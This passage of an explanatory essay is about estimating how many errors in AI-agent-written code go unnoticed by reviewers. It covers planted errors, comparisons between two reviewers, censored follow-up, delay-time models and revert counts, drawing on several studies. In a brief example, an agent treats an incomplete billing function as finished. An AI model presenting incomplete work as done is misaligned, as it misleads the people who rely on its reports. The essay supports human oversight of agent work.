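A billing function with a 5% chance of an error, an $r$ of 0.7, a potential loss of 600 minutes and a review time of ten minutes scores 2.1. New button colours with a 20% chance of an error, an $r$ of 0.9, a potential loss of ten minutes and a review time of five minutes score 0.36. She should review the billing function first, even though it is less likely to be wrong. A score below 1 means the review takes more time than it saves.

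A tax calculation that she has no way to test scores zero, however dangerous it is, because $r$ is zero. A zero score does not make the calculation safe to approve. Before spending time on a review, the team should find a reviewer who knows the tax rules or have someone write a test.

Agents can also choose what a person looks at by asking questions. One might ask whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, while another asks which time zone a daily report should use. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search old records for the answer, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

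An agent can sometimes benefit from asking a question earlier if it has other work to do while it waits for the answer. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so no method that scores each agent separately is always best. A method that considered agents in pairs reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18 to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. In the model, every answer is correct, so the result does not measure how many errors the questions prevent.

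Coordination of this kind might help at Anthropic. Hochstein recounts that an engineer there compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. But the model also assumes that each agent can tell what information it lacks. The agent that wrote the billing function treated the task as complete, so it had no question about refunds.

The developer can combine these rules. She might spend 150 of her 200 minutes on the 15 riskiest changes and the other 50 on five random changes from the remaining 85. If those 85 contain half of the errors, she will find one through the random reviews only about every five weeks. But without those reviews, she would learn about errors in the 85 only when they caused harm.

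## Measuring errors that nobody has noticed

A researcher can measure a driver's reaction time from a simulator recording by counting the frames between the lorry appearing and the driver braking. The detection probability, $r$, is harder to measure because nobody knows how many errors were present. A developer who finds eight errors in a month of agent work has an $r$ of 0.8 if there were 10 and 0.2 if there were 40, and her records look the same either way. She can calculate the detection delay only for errors that somebody has found, and errors found quickly are overrepresented among those.

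There are several ways to estimate what is missing, and they all rest on assumptions that can fail.

### Planting errors

A team can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting a known number in the work. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags, and software engineers call it error seeding. Suppose a team plants 20 errors and reviewers find 14 of them, so the detection rate $r$ is 0.7. The reviewers also find 21 real errors. If the real errors were as hard to find as the planted ones, there were about 21 / 0.7 = 30 real errors, and about nine remain.

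Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from about 0.48 to 0.86, which puts the number of real errors anywhere from 25 to 44.

A bigger problem is that someone has to think of an error to plant it, while the errors reviewers miss are often ones nobody thought of. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the 21 real errors they found came from a total of 70, and 49 remain. The team could make the test more realistic by undoing old fixes, especially for errors that took months to discover, although these are still errors that someone eventually found.

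Planting errors can also raise the $r$ that the team is trying to measure, because of the prevalence effect. Planting fewer errors reduces this effect, but then the team needs longer to collect enough data. Someone also has to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss. Otherwise, a planted billing error will reach customers unless something blocks the release. Screening doesn't have this problem because a projected knife exists only on the screener's monitor.

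### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two people who review the same work separately can estimate the number of errors in the same way. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, so her $r$ is about 0.5. If she found half of all the errors and her list has ten, there are about 20:

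$$N \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain unseen.

The formula assumes that an error one reviewer found is no easier than average for the other to find. Suppose the work contains another 20 errors that neither reviewer could have found, because neither thinks about refunds. Their lists and the estimate of 20 would not change, but 24 errors would remain undetected instead of four.

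The estimate can be far too low even when every error has some chance of being found. If there are 40 errors, half easy to find ($r$ = 0.9 for both reviewers) and half hard ($r$ = 0.1), each reviewer finds 20 on average, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of roughly 24 errors. The reviewers have already found nearly that many between them, but about 16 more remain.

The estimate can instead be too high if reviewers divide the work. If one concentrates on security and the other on billing, they might find only one error in common, and the formula would give 120. False alarms also raise the estimate, because a mistaken objection adds to one reviewer's list and rarely appears on the other's.

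A person and an AI are likely to make a better pair of reviewers for measuring unnoticed errors than two AIs, though two AIs would cost less. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. The AI reviewers' overlap probably reflects shared blind spots and not just thoroughness, since a panel of three of them made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that the human panel made. The percentages may differ for code, where there is more agreement about what counts as an error.

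### Following work after approval

A team can also keep a list of approved changes and record when someone finds an error in one. If nobody has found an error in a change after 30 days, the team knows only that any error in it takes more than 30 days to find. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Suppose a team approves 100 changes at the start of January and 100 at the start of March, and counts the known errors at the end of March. It has found an error in ten of the January changes, four of them within 30 days, and in four of the March changes. That is 14 out of 200, or 7%, but the March changes have had only a third as long to go wrong. A better estimate takes each period separately. In the first 30 days, 192 of 200 changes showed no error. Of the 96 January changes that got that far, 90 still showed none by day 90. So

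$$\frac{192}{200} \times \frac{90}{96} = 0.90$$

and about 10% of changes show an error within 90 days.

This calculation assumes that the March changes will behave like the January ones, which may not be true if the team switched to a new model in February. The calculation also goes wrong if developers tend to rewrite faulty code before anyone identifies the fault, because rewriting the code ends the follow-up early.

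A follow-up can miss errors that only a rare event would expose. If discoveries stop once errors have been found in 10% of changes, the other changes may be correct or may contain such errors. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* (2026), a personal analysis of a file-copying program, quotes a forum commenter who said that a security fix had exposed a coding error present since 2007. If that is true, even a ten-year follow-up would have counted the original code as sound. Another commenter argued that AI tools had recently uncovered more security holes in the program, which forced more changes and so caused more bugs. How quickly errors come to light therefore depends partly on how hard people look, and a comparison between two periods is fair only if people looked equally hard in both.

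### Fitting a model to inspection records

Maintenance engineers estimate $r$ from the number of defects found at each inspection and the number of breakdowns between inspections. Wang describes the usual method, maximum likelihood. The delay-time model predicts both numbers for any given $r$, defect rate and distribution of delay times, and the engineer chooses the combination that makes the actual record most probable.

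An English hospital had been checking its infusion pumps every six months, but a model fitted to their repair histories put the best interval for one type at about 30 days. That result also depended on the cost of a failure, which staff found extremely hard to estimate.

*A delay-time model for repairable machinery* (1997) estimates both the fitted values and their uncertainty, which can be very large. Wang reports a study of a metal press at a copper works, which staff inspected once a week. The estimate of $r$, which must lie between 0 and 1, was 0.90, but its standard error was about 3.5 times the estimate.

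A rough calculation suggests why. In the fitted model, 55% of defects cause a breakdown immediately, and the rest take 56 days on average. A defect that inspectors miss one week will usually still be there the next. If the fitted rates are per day and the press runs five days a week, an $r$ of 0.9 implies about 3.9 breakdowns a week and an $r$ of 0.5 implies about 4.1. The weekly count varies by about two through chance, so telling the two values of $r$ apart would take years of records.

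Engineers without good records can ask technicians. When a technician finds a defect, the engineer asks how long ago an inspection could have revealed it and how much longer the machine could have run. Technicians find these questions difficult. Developers can answer the first more easily because version control records when each line of code changed.

The method's main weakness for agent work is that it assumes everyone notices a failure when it happens. Code that leaks customers' addresses causes no visible breakdown, so a model fitted to recorded failures would underestimate the number of errors.

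### Counting reverts

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. Companies can count reverts without extra work, which makes them an attractive measure of quality.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

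Readers can easily mistake that share for the share of changes that people later reverted. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its changes two months after merging them, and its monthly output doubles in the meantime. Reverts will then make up only about 1% of the changes in the month when they happen. The distortion is small if most reverts happen within days of the merge.

A more serious problem is that people revert only the errors they notice. In the made-up example below, the error rate is 5% before the company adopts agents, and people notice 40% of errors. The last column shows what happens if the error rate doubles to 10% and the share of errors people notice halves to 20%.

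| | Before agents | After, same quality | After, worse quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with an error | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Errors noticed and reverted | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors left in the program | 30 | 60 | 160 |

At the company in the study, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% and may have made up for the decline in human review, but we can't tell from the revert rate whether it did.

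He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, the same developer was more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also more likely to open a new feature there. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so this is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes repaired old errors or new ones.

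According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study of its own staff, Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed to the same directory in the same month. They counted reverts, code deleted within 90 days and code deleted by bug fixes, among other signs of trouble. Deletions and reverts did not differ between the two kinds of code.

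This design rules out the explanation that better programmers use agents more, but people may still keep the difficult parts for themselves, which would make the agent look better than it is. An error in a year-end tax calculation could also go unnoticed for the full 90 days, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Reverts also miss errors that reviewers catch before a change is merged. Using data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that a larger share of code updates needed revision during review after firms adopted coding agents. The agents' first drafts may have been worse, or reviewers may have become more demanding. He and colleagues found slightly more comments on AI-authored changes but no extra rounds of revision.

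A company could audit changes that nobody has reverted to tell good quality from undiscovered errors. In the example, about 3% of unreverted changes contain an error if quality stayed the same, and about 8% if it got worse. If auditors catch 80% of errors, they would find about 10 in a random sample of 400 changes in the first case and 26 in the second. The auditors should not know who or what wrote each change, and they should run new tests instead of repeating the original review. The company could also plant errors before and after it adopts agents, to see whether people notice fewer of them afterward.

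### The minimum record

A field study of delegated work needs four dates for each error. This is how they might look for the billing function:

| Event | Date | What the study loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The error entered the work | 2 March | Which reviews could have found it |
| Someone reviewed the work | 4 and 18 March | The number of misses |
| Harm began | 31 March | The delay time |
| Someone found the error | 9 April | The detection delay |

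If a reviewer could have found the error from the start, the delay time was 29 days. The detection delay was 38 days, and two reviews missed the error.

An error does not always date from the change under review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code on the Claude Code team, and that a reviewer there spent most of its effort on code that already existed. If the team dated errors in that code by the review that found them, it would wrongly attribute them to new changes. An error can even enter without any change to the code. If a company starts to offer refunds in May, a billing function that was correct in March becomes wrong.

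The study should also record reviews that found nothing, since some of them will turn out to be misses. Suppose reviewers find 30 errors, and the dates show that those errors had already been through 45 earlier reviews in total. That makes 30 hits in 75 chances, so $r$ is 0.4. If another 20 errors went through three reviews each and nobody has found them, there were 135 chances and $r$ is 0.22. A small audit or a few planted errors would help show how much undetected errors inflate $r$.

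When a reviewer finds an error before it does harm, there is no date of harm to record. If someone had corrected the billing function on 18 March, researchers would know only that the delay time was longer than 16 days. The study should keep that error as a censored observation, because averaging only the errors that did harm would underestimate delay times.
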